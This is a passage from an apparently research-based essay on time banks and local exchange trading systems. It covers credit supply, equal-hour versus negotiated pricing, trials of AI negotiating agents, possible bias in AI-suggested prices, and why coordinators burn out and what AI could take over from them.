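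Expiring credits push people to spend, but under mutual credit the scheme can't simply delete them. If Ruth's three credits lapse while Omar still owes three hours, the balances no longer sum to zero. The scheme must either forgive Omar's debt or move Ruth's credits to another account. Expiry also hurts members who save for a good reason, such as an operation or old age. It would have made little difference in Toledo, where members didn't want to be repaid.

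Members can give credits they don't want to a community account, and a coordinator can spend them on behalf of people who can't earn their own. Xu and colleagues report that many mature time banks handle imbalances this way. For example, Ruth gives her three credits to the account, and the coordinator spends them on having Omar drive a housebound neighbour to the hospital, which brings Omar's balance back to zero. This suits generous members better than any other remedy because their gift goes to someone else, but it still requires a neighbour who will accept the lift.

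Clearing debts around a loop would help a group of time banks that share services, but it can't settle accounts within a single time bank. Suppose one town's time bank owes a second 40 hours, the second owes a third 30, and the third owes the first 50. Cancelling 30 hours from each debt leaves 10, 0 and 20 without anyone doing any work. Within a single time bank there is nothing left to cancel, because the ledger records only what each person owes or is owed overall, not who owes whom. If Ruth is at +3, Omar at −1 and Lena at −2, the accounts can return to zero only if Ruth accepts some help or gives her credits away.

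Members can also pool their balances. In the model, friends who share an account run out of credits less often and need to work less to feel safe, which leaves more jobs for everyone else. Kash and colleagues find that such groups usually benefit outsiders too. A time bank could let a family or a few neighbours hold one account. If the group becomes large, however, its members will do more for one another without using credits, and outsiders may lose some customers.

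### What AI could add

Nobody appears to have tried using AI to manage a time bank's credit supply, so the case for it rests on the model and on past failures. Some of the work doesn't need AI. For example, the Capitol Hill parents could have seen from a spreadsheet that their co-op was taking in more scrip than it spent.

Forecasting is harder. Babysitting, gardening and lifts all have seasons, and members may save in one season to spend in another. An AI clerk could learn the pattern from past trades and suggest raising the limit before a quiet month and lowering it afterwards. It could also detect when one person supplies most of another's income, as in Brno, and suggest new trading partners before that person leaves.

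To choose a sensible limit, the AI would need to know the balance at which members stop working. Kash and colleagues show how to infer this from balances alone. In a simulated group of 1,000, some members stopped at 13 credits and the rest at 20. When the number of people holding each balance was plotted on a logarithmic scale, the points fell along a straight line with a break at 13. The 2007 version of *Optimizing Scrip Systems* adds that a designer who knew members' preferences could then search for the crash point by calculating whether anyone would still work at different amounts of credit.

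A time bank with 72 members has too few accounts for this. Spread over 21 possible balances, they would average between three and four people per balance, and chance would hide any break. A conversational AI could instead ask each person how many hours they like to keep in hand and why. Some would give poor answers, but others might explain, for example, that they are saving for a hip operation, which a graph of balances would not show.

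AI could also steer jobs towards the people who need credits. Kash and colleagues assume in their model that volunteers are chosen at random, but they suggest favouring those with the lowest balances. If Omar and Dev both offer to drive Lena, and Omar is in debit, he gets the job. This directs credits to people who are short of them without creating more. The researchers could not analyse this case mathematically, and they warn that it might weaken people's reasons to save. It would seldom make a difference in a scheme where most jobs have at most one volunteer.

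Prompts could help members spend unused credits. Reminding Ruth that she has 57 hours is unlikely to persuade her if she thinks asking is selfish. But if the message adds that Omar drives and would like to work off his debit, she can see that accepting a lift would help him. This may not ease people's embarrassment at asking, and the suggestion might work better coming from a coordinator who knows Ruth.

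### What could go wrong

Kash and colleagues advise designers to "keep adding money until the system is about to experience a monetary crash", but to leave a margin because a small mistake could cause the crash. In one of their simulations, an average holding of 9.5 credits was close to ideal, and the scheme crashed at between 10.25 and 10.5. But if a fifth of the members each created one fake account, it crashed at 9.5.

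Fake accounts have this effect because they make their owners more likely to get each job. These members then feel safe with fewer credits and stop working sooner. Any other advantage in winning jobs has the same effect, such as a personal agent that answers requests within a second. So an AI that had tuned the credit supply to members' old habits could cause a crash when a fifth of them got faster agents. A volunteer scheme gains little by running so close to the limit and risks a lot, because members who can't find help for a month may not come back when the AI corrects its mistake.

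Free help from AI can also reduce the need for credits. The model's result on altruists applies to any request that people can meet for free outside the scheme. Members who ask a chatbot to explain a form or practise Spanish with them are better off, but they spend fewer credits, and people like Lena lose the chance to earn them. In the model, the right response is to reduce the supply of credit. An AI with data only on the fall in trade might increase it instead, as if members were short of credits.

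Credit limits set separately for each member are hard for members to check, and they could fall just when someone has lost their main customer and needs time to find another. A single limit for everyone is cruder, but members can understand it and debate it at a meeting. If limits vary, each member should be able to see the reason for theirs and ask a person to change it.

Personal agents add the danger that everyone reacts at once. Suppose members hold two credits on average, have a threshold of four, and all use agents built on the same language model. A notice goes out that credits are plentiful, and every agent lowers its owner's threshold to two. As in the earlier example, everybody ends up with two credits and all work stops. If only half the agents had reacted, the others would have gone on accepting jobs. People differ in how closely they read notices and how soon they act on them,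 which protects a scheme from this kind of simultaneous reaction.

Agents may also look ahead more than people usually bother to. Kash and colleagues assume that adjustments happen slowly enough for members to ignore future ones. If an agent expects the coordinator to raise credit limits next month, it may turn down work now, because its owner will soon be able to borrow instead. The coordinator's own plan would then cause a shortage of workers.

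None of these tools can create wants. The Capitol Hill co-op could order couples to go out twice a year, but it couldn't make them willing to while they were short of scrip. Issuing more scrip solved that problem because couples already wanted evenings out. In Toledo, members had more than enough skills to offer one another but saw no need for them. An AI could search their conversations for something they might accept, and sometimes it would find a real need that a person had been too proud or too busy to mention. But if it pressed members to order haircuts and lifts they didn't want, it would balance the accounts by wasting their neighbours' time.

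## What an hour of work is worth

The Capitol Hill co-op could charge a single price because an evening's babysitting is much the same whoever does it. A scheme that also offers plumbing, gardening and Spanish lessons has to decide whether an hour of each should cost the same. Time banks price every hour equally, while in a LETS the buyer and seller agree a price. The choice affects who joins, what they offer and how much they have to argue about, and it determines what is left for an AI to negotiate.

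### The case for each rule

Everyone has the same twenty-four hours in a day. In *Democratic Value and Money for Decentralized Digital Society*, Ford (2018) compares this with each citizen's equal vote in an election, and thinks it makes time a more stable and democratic measure of value than scarce goods.

Supporters of equal hours also distrust wages as a guide to what work is worth. A wage depends on how scarce a skill is and how much money its buyers have, so important work can pay badly. In YES! Magazine's *Time Banking*, one of the movement's pioneers gives the example of raising healthy children, which the market fails to reward. Peter North's *Alternative currencies* connects equal hours with feminist arguments that labour markets undervalue the work women usually do. A time bank that used market rates would undervalue the same work.

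The rule is also practical, because members don't need to know the going rate for anything and nobody has to tell an elderly neighbour that her hour is worth a quarter of theirs. That conversation would bring back the shame Mizushima wanted to avoid.

A time bank could count training as work and still pay nearly equal rates, despite the common objection, which North reports, that an hour with a lawyer draws on twenty years of training and experience. If a lawyer studies for 6,000 hours and then practises for 60,000, paying for all 66,000 hours means 1.1 credits for each hour of practice. Fees and years without income would raise the figure, but they would have to be very large to justify charging four times as much as a cleaner.

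The complaint that crediting every hour equally rewards slow work is harder to answer. A decorator who takes six hours to do a room earns twice as many credits as one who does it equally well in three. Members can agree on the number of hours beforehand, but then they are negotiating a price for the job.

Negotiated prices can reflect differences that hours don't measure, such as a filthy job, a call-out on a Sunday night, or a skill that only one member has. They also let a seller charge a poor neighbour less. A study for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation found that most LETS had no official link between their unit and the pound, which left buyer and seller free to "agree what is right for them".

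Freely set prices can also correct imbalances. North describes LETS members who charged a lot, built up credits they couldn't spend, and then lowered their prices. In a time bank, a member whose credits are piling up can't offer a discount.

### A plumber among gardeners

Suppose a plumber earns £40 an hour and a gardener £15. In a time bank, an hour of plumbing buys an hour of gardening, so the plumber gives up £40 in pay to avoid a £15 bill, and the gardener gains the £25 she loses. If she worked that hour for cash instead, she could hire the gardener for two hours and forty minutes.

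The plumber's departure also makes the time bank less attractive to everyone else. A time bank might have five members who charge cash customers £40 an hour for plumbing, £30 for bookkeeping, £20 for Spanish lessons, £15 for gardening and £13 for cleaning. Each member spends their credits evenly on the other four services and has paying customers for any hour they don't give to the time bank.

The plumber gets help worth £19.50 on average for an hour of her work, so she leaves. The bookkeeper then gets help worth only £16 on average, and leaves too. The teacher, whose hour is worth £20, would now get an average of £14, and after the teacher leaves, the gardener could get only cleaning, worth £13. Once the gardener also leaves, the cleaner has nobody to trade with.

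Members may also value each other's company, or the principle of equal hours. The table shows which members stay if these benefits add a fixed amount to the value of each hour exchanged.

| Added value per hour | Members who stay |
|---|---|
| £0 | Cleaner only, so no trade |
| £10 | Teacher, gardener, cleaner |
| £16 | Bookkeeper, teacher, gardener, cleaner |
| £21 | All five |

At £10, the bookkeeper would have stayed if the plumber had, because the plumber's services raise the average value of what a credit can buy. So persuading one person with a scarce skill to join can keep others in the scheme.

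The example makes the problem look worse than it often is, because it assumes that everyone can sell another hour for cash. A retired plumber may not want to, and an unemployed one may have no customers. Linton and Cahn hoped to put this idle capacity to use. Birch and Liesch (1997), in *Moneyless exchange*, surveyed 371 members of Australian LETS and found that the schemes appealed most to people who were unemployed or had low household incomes. Tax can also narrow the gap. If the plumber keeps 70 percent of her cash earnings and owes no tax on credits, she gives up £28 for the hour instead of £40.

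The loss is also small when people trade little. Many members of Portland West gave about eight hours a year. If the plumber gave that many and took gardening in return, she would lose £200. But trading hours equally costs the most to members whose skills are in greatest demand, and plumbers are in more demand than most. If members called her out for 50 hours a year, she would lose £1,250.

She may also stay in the time bank but stop offering plumbing, because an hour of walking dogs earns the same credit and may be more pleasant. The membership list would still include a plumber, but nobody could get a leak fixed.

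Members disagree over the rule that everyone's time has equal value. *Unequal time for unequal value* (Shih, Bellotti and colleagues, 2015) analysed 33,000 exchanges in the three largest time banks on hOurworld, which had over 3,500 members, and surveyed 446 members of more than 120 time banks. It concluded that the rule caused tension between members who joined mainly for practical benefits and those with idealistic or altruistic motives, and it recommended offering the two groups different rewards. The survey covered members, so it probably missed many people who had left over the rule or never joined because of it.

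Yet letting people set their own prices didn't bring in many plumbers either. Hounslow LETS let members set their prices, but they could still hardly ever get home repairs. North writes that aromatherapy and counselling outnumbered plumbing and electrical work in LETS generally. A plumber in a LETS could charge 40 units an hour, but could spend them only on what other members offered. The range of services on offer matters at least as much as the pricing rule. A time bank that stopped valuing everyone's hours equally could lose members who joined for that principle and still have no plumber.

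Ford thinks valuing every hour equally is most practical where members do similar kinds of work, as in Mizushima's bank, which concentrated on care. If members could all earn about the same wage elsewhere, nobody loses much by trading hour for hour.

### When members name the price

Members of Manchester LETS could decide what its unit, the bobbin, was worth, and North describes the confusion that followed. Some members treated a bobbin as a pound and bargained freely. Others thought it was "like" a pound but wanted a recommended hourly rate. A group who called themselves the bob-a-jobbers paid one bobbin for any job, however long it took. Others varied the price according to how much they enjoyed the work or liked the other person. Some distrusted the currency and did favours without it.

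Members with different ideas of a bobbin struggled to agree on a price. Britain had no minimum wage yet, so a cleaner might think ten bobbins an hour compared well with cash rates, while a homoeopath wanted payment for her years of training. If the homoeopath charged thirty, one hour of her work bought three of the cleaner's. This difference mattered as long as members were expected to work off their debts, although some members thought it didn't because anyone could create bobbins by spending them.

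Most LETS tried to avoid such arguments by recommending a rate. LETSLink UK puts the usual range at four to ten units an hour, and JRF found four or five in its case studies. Civilresistance.info's *Local exchange trading system*, which calls LETS "a great equalising system", gives Bradford's rate as five. North notes that Ideal LETS in Bristol chose twenty to suit professional members who were used to charging high fees for counselling and aromatherapy. A Brighton scheme chose twelve to discourage people from thinking in pounds.

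Members didn't have to follow the recommended rates, and they found it hard to forget cash prices. One person in Hounslow told Aldridge and Patterson that "people have such an ingrained sense of value with money". The member there who didn't know how many cranes to pay for tree work would probably have started by asking what a tree surgeon charged.

Most of the LETS members Birch and Liesch surveyed in Australia said they generally bought and sold at about the cash price. This saves haggling but brings back the differences in wages. If the plumber charges 40 units an hour and the gardener 15, the gardener still has to work two hours and forty minutes for an hour of plumbing. The LETS helps him trade when he is short of pounds, but it doesn't improve his rate of exchange.

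Prices can also differ between schemes. Gomez notes that common products cost different amounts in different Argentine barter networks, which encouraged people to buy where prices were low and sell where they were high.

Ithaca HOURS set a standard rate for an hour's work but let people negotiate. Each note was good for "one hour labor or its negotiated value in goods or services". The environmental writer Donella Meadows (1994) called the notes "a leveling force" that raised the minimum wage, but acknowledged that a babysitter might accept a quarter of an HOUR for an hour's work. That babysitter would earn the equivalent of $2.50 an hour, so the standard rate raised low pay only when people kept to it.

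Someone who earned a full HOUR for each hour's work did well by local standards. Jacob and colleagues report in their history of the currency that most service workers in Ithaca earned the state minimum wage of $5.15 in 2003. But few people traded enough HOURS for this to matter. *The Social and Cultural Capital of Community Currency* (Jacob, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 2004) reports interviews with 42 users in 2002, who had earned an average of $300 in HOURS over the previous year. At one HOUR per hour, that is 30 hours' work and about $145 more than the 2003 minimum wage would have paid.

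Even these figures are probably high for a typical user, because the organisers chose about 120 active users from 800 listings for the researchers to approach. Charging more would not have helped everyone. One of the 42 held $1,500 worth of notes and another held $7,000, which suggests they had trouble spending what they had already earned.

HOURS did attract skilled workers. Meadows found nine electricians, five roofers and four lawyers among the 1,200 listings in 1994. They could charge more than one HOUR for an hour's work, and could also spend the notes at restaurants, cinemas and grocery stores, or on rent with some landlords. The listings can't show whether the higher rates or the places to spend HOURS drew them in.

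### Prices from a calculation

A time bank could calculate a price for every service instead of fixing the price of an hour or leaving each pair to haggle. *Constrained Pseudo-Market Equilibrium* (Echenique, Miralles and Zhang, 2020) shows how this would work in theory. Members state how much of each service they can provide and which services they would like. The time bank then calculates prices at which members ask for no more of any service than is available.

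Suppose members offer ten hours of plumbing and forty of gardening this month, and want to spend equal amounts on each. An hour of plumbing then costs four times as much as an hour of gardening. If another plumber joins and offers ten more hours, plumbing costs only twice as much as gardening. The price depends on supply and demand inside the time bank, so gardening could cost more than plumbing in one with several retired plumbers and one gardener.

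These prices need not make members' spending power as unequal as the market does. If *v* is the value of everything a member offers at the calculated prices, that member's budget is

α + (1 − α) × *v*,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the scheme chooses. At α = 1, everyone has the same budget of 1. As α approaches 0, people's budgets approach the value of what they offer. Suppose the plumber's services are worth 1.5 and the gardener's 0.5. Halfway, at α = 0.5, the plumber can spend 1.25 and the gardener 0.75. This simplifies matters by keeping prices the same, whereas in practice they would change with α.

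Echenique and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about people's preferences, suitable prices exist for any α above 0. The resulting allocation can't be changed to make one member better off without making someone else worse off. When α is 0, suitable prices may not exist.

The model takes as given what each member can provide, so it can't be used to predict whether the plumber will keep offering her services. At α = 1 she gets the same budget whether she offers plumbing or dog-walking. Echenique and colleagues also expect members to have good reason to report their wants honestly in large markets, but a small time bank with only one plumber doesn't meet that condition. And the theorem gives no reason to prefer one value of α over another, so members would still have to settle their original disagreement about how equal to be.

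### AI agents that haggle

The calculation above doesn't need AI, but if members keep setting prices one trade at a time, AI agents could do the haggling for them.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees of the AI company let agents buy and sell their belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude, the company's model, in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers in the office's messaging system and bargained in ordinary language, without asking the employees to approve anything. Unlike the simulated traders in BazaarBench, they traded real possessions, which the employees later brought in and exchanged.

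Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants exchanged goods for real in only one of the four, an all-Opus market, and didn't learn which it was until they had completed a survey on all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

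In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the four markets, Opus on average earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. Part of the average difference may have come from Opus finding better opportunities, since the agents chose whom to deal with.

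The participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages could hide unfairness to Haiku users. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 unfair to the buyer, someone who got bad deals in both roles would still average about 4. But other answers also suggest that participants did not notice. Opus users were only slightly more satisfied with their deals, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

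Anthropic has since released stronger models than either of these, so the size of the gap is out of date. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and they traded goods instead of services. But people in a LETS might well have agents of different quality, and they probably wouldn't find a bad price any easier to spot.

The differences are about 13 percent of the average price for sellers and 12 percent for buyers. If they carried over to a LETS, a member who would otherwise earn and spend 100 units a year might earn 87 and spend 112. After four years, this member would be 100 units in debit and would look like a free rider to a coordinator, despite having given as much help as they had received.

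Giving everybody the same model would remove this source of inequality. Valuing all hours equally would also prevent most of it, since no agent could negotiate a higher rate for an hour. A better agent might still get its owner more pleasant jobs, or persuade the other side to count travel time.

### A neutral AI after the deal

An AI can also help both sides improve an agreement they have already made. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* with 344 people, recruited online and paired up to negotiate by text chat. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web address by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. Each could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good agreement, and the two did not compete for it.

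Half the experiment ended there. In the other half, once a pair agreed, an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed the two people separately and confidentially about what they wanted. A second agent used both interviews to draft a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both people accepted it.

A buyer who urgently needs the address hides this while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. After they have agreed on a price, the buyer can safely reveal the deadline, and may learn that the seller wants to finish quickly too. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this kind of second round in 1985, but earlier software for it had little success. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with room to improve their deal did so, and they had to reopen the bargaining themselves.

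When the AI drafted the new terms, both people accepted them in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 percent. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. Average satisfaction with the final agreement, on a seven-point scale, was 5.64 with the AI and 4.90 without it. Fairness ratings were also higher with the AI, at 5.55 compared with 4.84.

The AI kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two. It added terms such as when to pay, how to transfer the address and who would cover the fees. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements had included anything besides the price, and much of that repeated the price or who would own the address.

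It is harder to say how much better the new agreements were. People in the comparison group had no interview after their deal, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention, or from hearing that a proposal was good for both sides. Participants also rated the agreements before they could learn whether the new terms worked. Still, the additions were sensible, and many arguments between neighbours are about similar details.

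Suppose Ruth has agreed to repair Omar's fence for three credits. In private, Ruth tells the AI that she can't lift the posts alone, and Omar tells it that he has spare timber and would like to learn how to do the job. The AI suggests that they work on Saturday, that Omar supplies the timber and lifts the posts, and that they stop after three hours even if some panels remain. Ruth still earns three credits, but both now know what they are agreeing to. Settling the details this way could also have helped the Ithaca member with the blurred photographs.

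Unlike the people in the experiment, neighbours may trade again. If Omar tells a neutral AI that he would have paid five credits and Ruth finds out, she could ask for five next time. The AI would therefore have to keep his secret in later deals as well. Members may also want a short interview or none for a one-hour job.

### Bias in suggested prices

An AI that suggests prices could treat people unfairly even if it serves both sides. It might recommend a lower rate to a woman than to a man for the same work, or a lower rate for cleaning than for other work because cleaners usually earn less.

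Project Deal and the web-address experiment provide little evidence on the first of these. Yang and Nyarko found that men and women accepted the AI's proposals at similar rates, but the AI had left almost every price unchanged. Anthropic cites 2025 work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's demographics and the way they prompt their agents affect how well the agents do. That is a reason to test any system that advises on prices. A scheme could describe the same job several times, changing only the person's name, age or sex, and compare the suggested prices.

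Anthropic's results also show a subtler source of inequality. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, the aggressive instructions made no significant difference. The agents largely reproduced their owners' expectations. If a cleaner in a LETS has learned to ask for ten units and a homoeopath is used to asking for thirty, that gap would remain even if both had agents that represented them faithfully.

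An accurate AI doesn't solve this either. If it has learned what people pay in cash, it may correctly report £40 an hour for plumbing and £15 for gardening. Someone who supports equal hours thinks those prices are unfair, so a more accurate estimate won't help. Easy access to cash prices could even make a LETS less equal, because members who once settled on a round number would now know how much more the plumber could earn elsewhere.

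A scheme could have its AI suggest prices based only on past trades within the group, but there would often be too few. Hounslow's two home-repair trades, for example, would not have been enough to price a third reliably. The AI could instead give the scheme's own recommended rate first, and mention cash prices only when a member asks.

### What members still have to decide

AI can settle many disputes over facts and terms. It can estimate how long a job should take, remind people what they agreed, and work out who should pay for materials such as paint. It might also spare people some of the embarrassment of raising these matters.

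An AI can't settle in the same way whether everyone's hours should be equal. The cleaner and the homoeopath in Manchester could agree on how long each had trained and what each earned in cash, and still disagree about what an hour of their work should buy. An AI could estimate which members would leave under each rule, but the group would have to decide whether to keep hours equal if that meant losing the plumber. It makes sense to decide this together, because in Manchester members each followed their own rule and had to argue about it again with every new partner.

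A time bank that votes to value everyone's hours equally can still use AI to make the rule less costly for people with scarce skills. For example, the AI could send the plumber only to serious leaks and help a handy neighbour change a tap washer. If this cut the plumber's work for the time bank from 50 hours a year to eight, the rule would cost her £200 a year instead of £1,250, and she might be willing to give that much.

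## The work of coordinators and why they burn out

In most time banks, a coordinator, often called a broker in British schemes, judges whether a leak needs the plumber or only a handy neighbour. Coordinators also sign up members, keep the directory, write the newsletter and look for funding. Many burn out, and a time bank often declines after its coordinator leaves. AI can now do much of the paperwork, which might keep some coordinators in the job, but paperwork is only part of what tires them.

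### What the job involves

When coordinators sign people up, they explain that members should receive help as well as give it, and they help newcomers who insist they have nothing to offer. Silver Spring Timebank in Maryland, which has more than 400 members, opens an account only after a newcomer has attended an orientation on Zoom, and then assigns a mentor, according to Saxapahaw Timebank's *Research Meeting with Mary Murphy from Silver Springs Timebank* (2025).

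Some schemes also check applicants, though Silver Spring makes no background checks. Stevenage Borough Council, in southern England, drafted an advertisement for a volunteer coordinator whose tasks included checking references before approving anyone (Co-operative Councils Innovation Network, *Cooperative Community Bank of Kindness*, 2024).

The coordinator then helps members list their offers and requests, and removes the ones that have lapsed. Introducing members to each other takes more judgement. Burgess (2014), in *Evaluation of the Cambridgeshire Timebanks*, describes an 82-year-old woman who loved gardening but could hardly get down her path because of six-foot nettles. Two members spent two hours clearing the front garden, which was enough for her to start pottering in it again. The coordinator had seen that she needed help with the worst of the weeds but that she did not want anyone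 to take over the garden.

Events bring strangers together and give frail people a way to take part. One Cambridgeshire member had Parkinson's disease and dementia, and her coordinator could include her only through the coffee morning. Somebody has to book the room, invite people and make sure they talk to one another.

Funders want reports, but much of what coordinators achieve is hard to report. One coordinator asked Burgess how to record that a woman had been slumped on her sofa when the coordinator arrived and was sitting up laughing when the coordinator left. Coordinators also have to apply for grants, keep up social media and manage volunteers, and *Running a Timebank*, a toolkit for New Zealand coordinators, warns them that "everything will fall into your lap."

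### How long it takes and what it costs

Estimates of the workload differ widely. The estimate in Stevenage's advertisement was about four hours a week to begin with. A founder of the time bank in Dunedin, New Zealand, wrote on a University of Otago blog that it had hired a coordinator for 14 hours. After a two-year evaluation of British time banks, Seyfang concluded in *The Time Of Our Lives* (2002) that coordinating one should be a full-time job.

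The most useful figures on how much trading coordinators' work produces also come from New Zealand. *Synthesis Report* (Fitzgerald and gieryn, 2021) draws on interviews with at least 31 people from 20 time banks, 16 of them active. The schemes averaged 237 members but only 36 trades a month, so the average member received help about twice a year. A coordinator on Dunedin's hours at such a scheme would work about 1.7 paid hours per trade, though some of that time would go to events and other work not counted as trades.

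Of the active New Zealand time banks, 87 percent had paid coordinators, compared with only about a quarter of the American time banks that Xu and colleagues studied. An earlier American survey they cite found 38.3 percent. The gap between the countries is probably smaller than it looks, because the New Zealand figure excludes any time bank that lost its coordinator and stopped trading, while the American sample includes start-ups and schemes that had closed.

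Burgess calculated what paid coordination cost in Cambridgeshire, where four new time banks each received £12,000 a year, mainly for a part-time coordinator. One, in the town of March, closed after about eight months. The other three had received £49,000 by October 2013 and recorded 2,366 hours of exchange. That is £21 of funding for each hour, more than three times the minimum wage.

The full cost was higher, because the £49,000 leaves out the money spent in March, free rooms and council officers' time. Members also spent 379 of the recorded hours at social events. But new schemes cost more per hour because the coordinator has to recruit people before they can trade. In Somersham, the oldest of the four schemes, the average cost per hour fell from £34 to £21 in eight months. During those months, £8,000 of funding supported 696 more hours, at about £11.50 each.

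Even £11.50 was nearly twice the minimum wage at the time, so a council that only wanted gardens weeded could have hired people to do it for less. The case for paying a coordinator must therefore depend on the friendships and confidence that members gain. Burgess's interviews include many accounts of these gains, some from people who had known nobody in their village, but surveys before and after joining showed only slight changes.

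### When the money stops

Burgess thought the Cambridgeshire schemes were unlikely to continue without funding for their coordinators, since no local volunteers seemed willing to take over. Portland West and most of the time banks in Galicia closed after their grant money ran out. But time banks don't always need paid staff. St Neots, near the Cambridgeshire schemes, had run one with a volunteer coordinator for about two years at very low cost. This approach depends on finding the right volunteer and on that person continuing in the role.

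Grants are still hard to rely on. In the 2025/26 funding round, the council in Nelson, New Zealand, told a new time bank that it would receive $15,000, enough to employ a coordinator. After the group had spent several weeks preparing, the council decided to favour projects with clearer effects on carbon emissions and withdrew the offer, Top South Now reported. Wellington Timebank depends entirely on grants and fundraising, including to pay its part-time staff.

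Funders can also influence whom the coordinator recruits. Several in Cambridgeshire wanted a focus on older people because they hoped to reduce demand for care. But as one coordinator pointed out, "you can't have a timebank with just older people". Some members need to be able to do physical jobs, such as moving furniture.

### Six stages in the life of a time bank

Xu and colleagues spent more than six years studying how time banks change. They asked the founders and coordinators of the 23 American time banks in their study how each had begun, who ran it, what had gone wrong and, if it had closed, why. They identified six stages of change from the answers.

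| Stage | What happens | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | A founder plans the scheme | The founder often has little help and no pay |
| Launch | The first members join | People may want only to give or only to receive |
| Development | Members trade regularly | Many join but never trade |
| Consolidation | The founder hands over to others | The founder is exhausted and has no successor |
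| Orphaned | Some members still trade, but nobody coordinates | Newcomers can't find a way in |
| Defunct | Recorded trading stops | Any further help depends on friendships |

A scheme need not pass through every stage before it closes. In Collingswood, New Jersey, the founder of Cooper River Hour Share gave up before it opened. She needed a paying job, could find nobody else to lead, and lost heart when another founder told her how much work it took.

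Burnout came up in many of the interviews. The coordinator of the Orange County Time Bank in California had a full-time job and ran the scheme in her spare time, until it took up every weekend. Others had no time to help, so she had to step back. Another founder had begun without a team because she loved the idea and "took off with it". When she stopped years later, nobody else knew how to run the time bank.

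When a scheme loses its coordinator, the software still works and old members remember who does what. One member performed a wedding for someone who knew she had once offered to perform them. But she said new members "didn't know where to start and who to ask". After its founder left, the Media Time Bank in Pennsylvania spent so long looking for new leaders that all the offers and requests on its website expired within a year. Members who looked for help there found nothing and forgot about the time bank.

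Burnout can be a result of a scheme's decline as well as a cause, because it is exhausting to keep organising events that few people attend. The interviews make burnout look like the main cause, but people who have given years to a time bank may overestimate how much it depended on them. Still, members also noticed the difference coordinators made. One in Cambridgeshire said that their scheme was "a bit stuck" after the coordinator, who knew everyone, had left and a new one had to learn.

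Pay doesn't prevent burnout. The Cambridgeshire coordinators were paid, but some worked more hours than the grant covered. One described waking at four in the morning, sweating. When another asked what to do, the only answer was that it was "your timebank". Some newcomers needed formal care rather than a neighbour's help, which put a lot of responsibility on the coordinators. One coordinator pointed out having no training in end-of-life care.

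Some schemes reduce the strain by dividing the job. At Time Trade Circle in Cambridge, Massachusetts, each board member looks after one area, such as orientations or helping members. Silver Spring has six volunteer teams, who earn hours for their work and take turns answering email. In London, a buddy scheme started in 2015 paired new brokers with experienced ones, according to Timebanking UK (2020). The charity's 2026 training programme covers burnout prevention. These arrangements need enough willing people, which the Orange County coordinator lacked.

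### Why different software was not the answer

Fitzgerald and gieryn wrote their study for the software working group of New Zealand's time-bank association, and asked coordinators what tools they wished for. The coordinators spent most of their time signing people up, doing outreach, keeping members engaged, and handling administration. They enjoyed connecting people and felt most successful when signing someone up was quicker and more personal. Legal and bureaucratic tasks got in the way.

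Their main software, Community Weaver 3, clearly caused trouble. Coordinators wanted better search and notifications to reduce their work in starting exchanges. Yet Fitzgerald and gieryn predicted that "more, or different, software will neither change nor resolve the problem". They didn't think the software was the biggest problem, and members take part in too many different ways for one program to handle. This conclusion is more persuasive coming from a software group, which had reason to hope for a technical solution. But it was based on interviews rather than a trial, and Fitzgerald and gieryn still recommended simple tools to automate repetitive tasks.

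Tucson Traders, an older scheme in Arizona, declined even after it eliminated most of its bookkeeping. The successor to LETSonora, it grew to more than 200 participants, and its volunteers could not keep up with recording the trades, even on a computer. So the scheme let members draw out their credit as paper notes and pay one another by hand. Thomas Greco recalls in the excerpt published by P2P Foundation that the volunteers grew tired anyway, and that trading had virtually stopped by the fourth or fifth year. People had lost interest in the potlucks and trading fairs, and they lived all over town.

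Stevenage tried to run a time bank with good software but no local coordinator. The council's staff had no time to run it, so the council hired Made Open, a software company, to build a website for one ward and help members join remotely. The pilot lasted twelve weeks from December 2023. Many people showed interest at events, but only 21 joined. They posted seven offers and one request, and exchanged five hours of help.

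The council concluded that recruitment was difficult without a local coordinator, and the Co-operative Councils Innovation Network's *The St Nicholas Little Bank of Kindness* (2025) reports that the lack of one also slowed momentum. This is plausible, but the pilot was short, began just before Christmas, and had no comparison ward with a coordinator, and some residents lacked the skills to use the website. The council's full report describes a core group who traded regularly, which is hard to reconcile with five hours traded among 21 people.

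### What AI could take over

The software in these examples mostly did nothing until somebody typed something in. A current AI system can write the newsletter, ask members whether their offers still stand, and draft a report for a funder from the ledger. Fitzgerald and Gieryn's prediction may therefore now be too pessimistic about paperwork, though it may still be right about the rest of the job.

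| Task | What AI could do | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Answer questions and fill in a profile from a conversation | Meet the newcomer |
| Checks | Request references and chase replies | Decide whom to admit |
| Directory | Contact members and update entries | Ring those who don't reply |
| Introductions | Suggest pairs and arrange a time | Judge whether they will get on |
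| Events | Send invitations and reminders | Welcome people and introduce them |
| Reports | Add up hours and write a draft | Check it against what happened |
| Fundraising | Find grants and draft applications | Decide what to promise and win the funder's trust |

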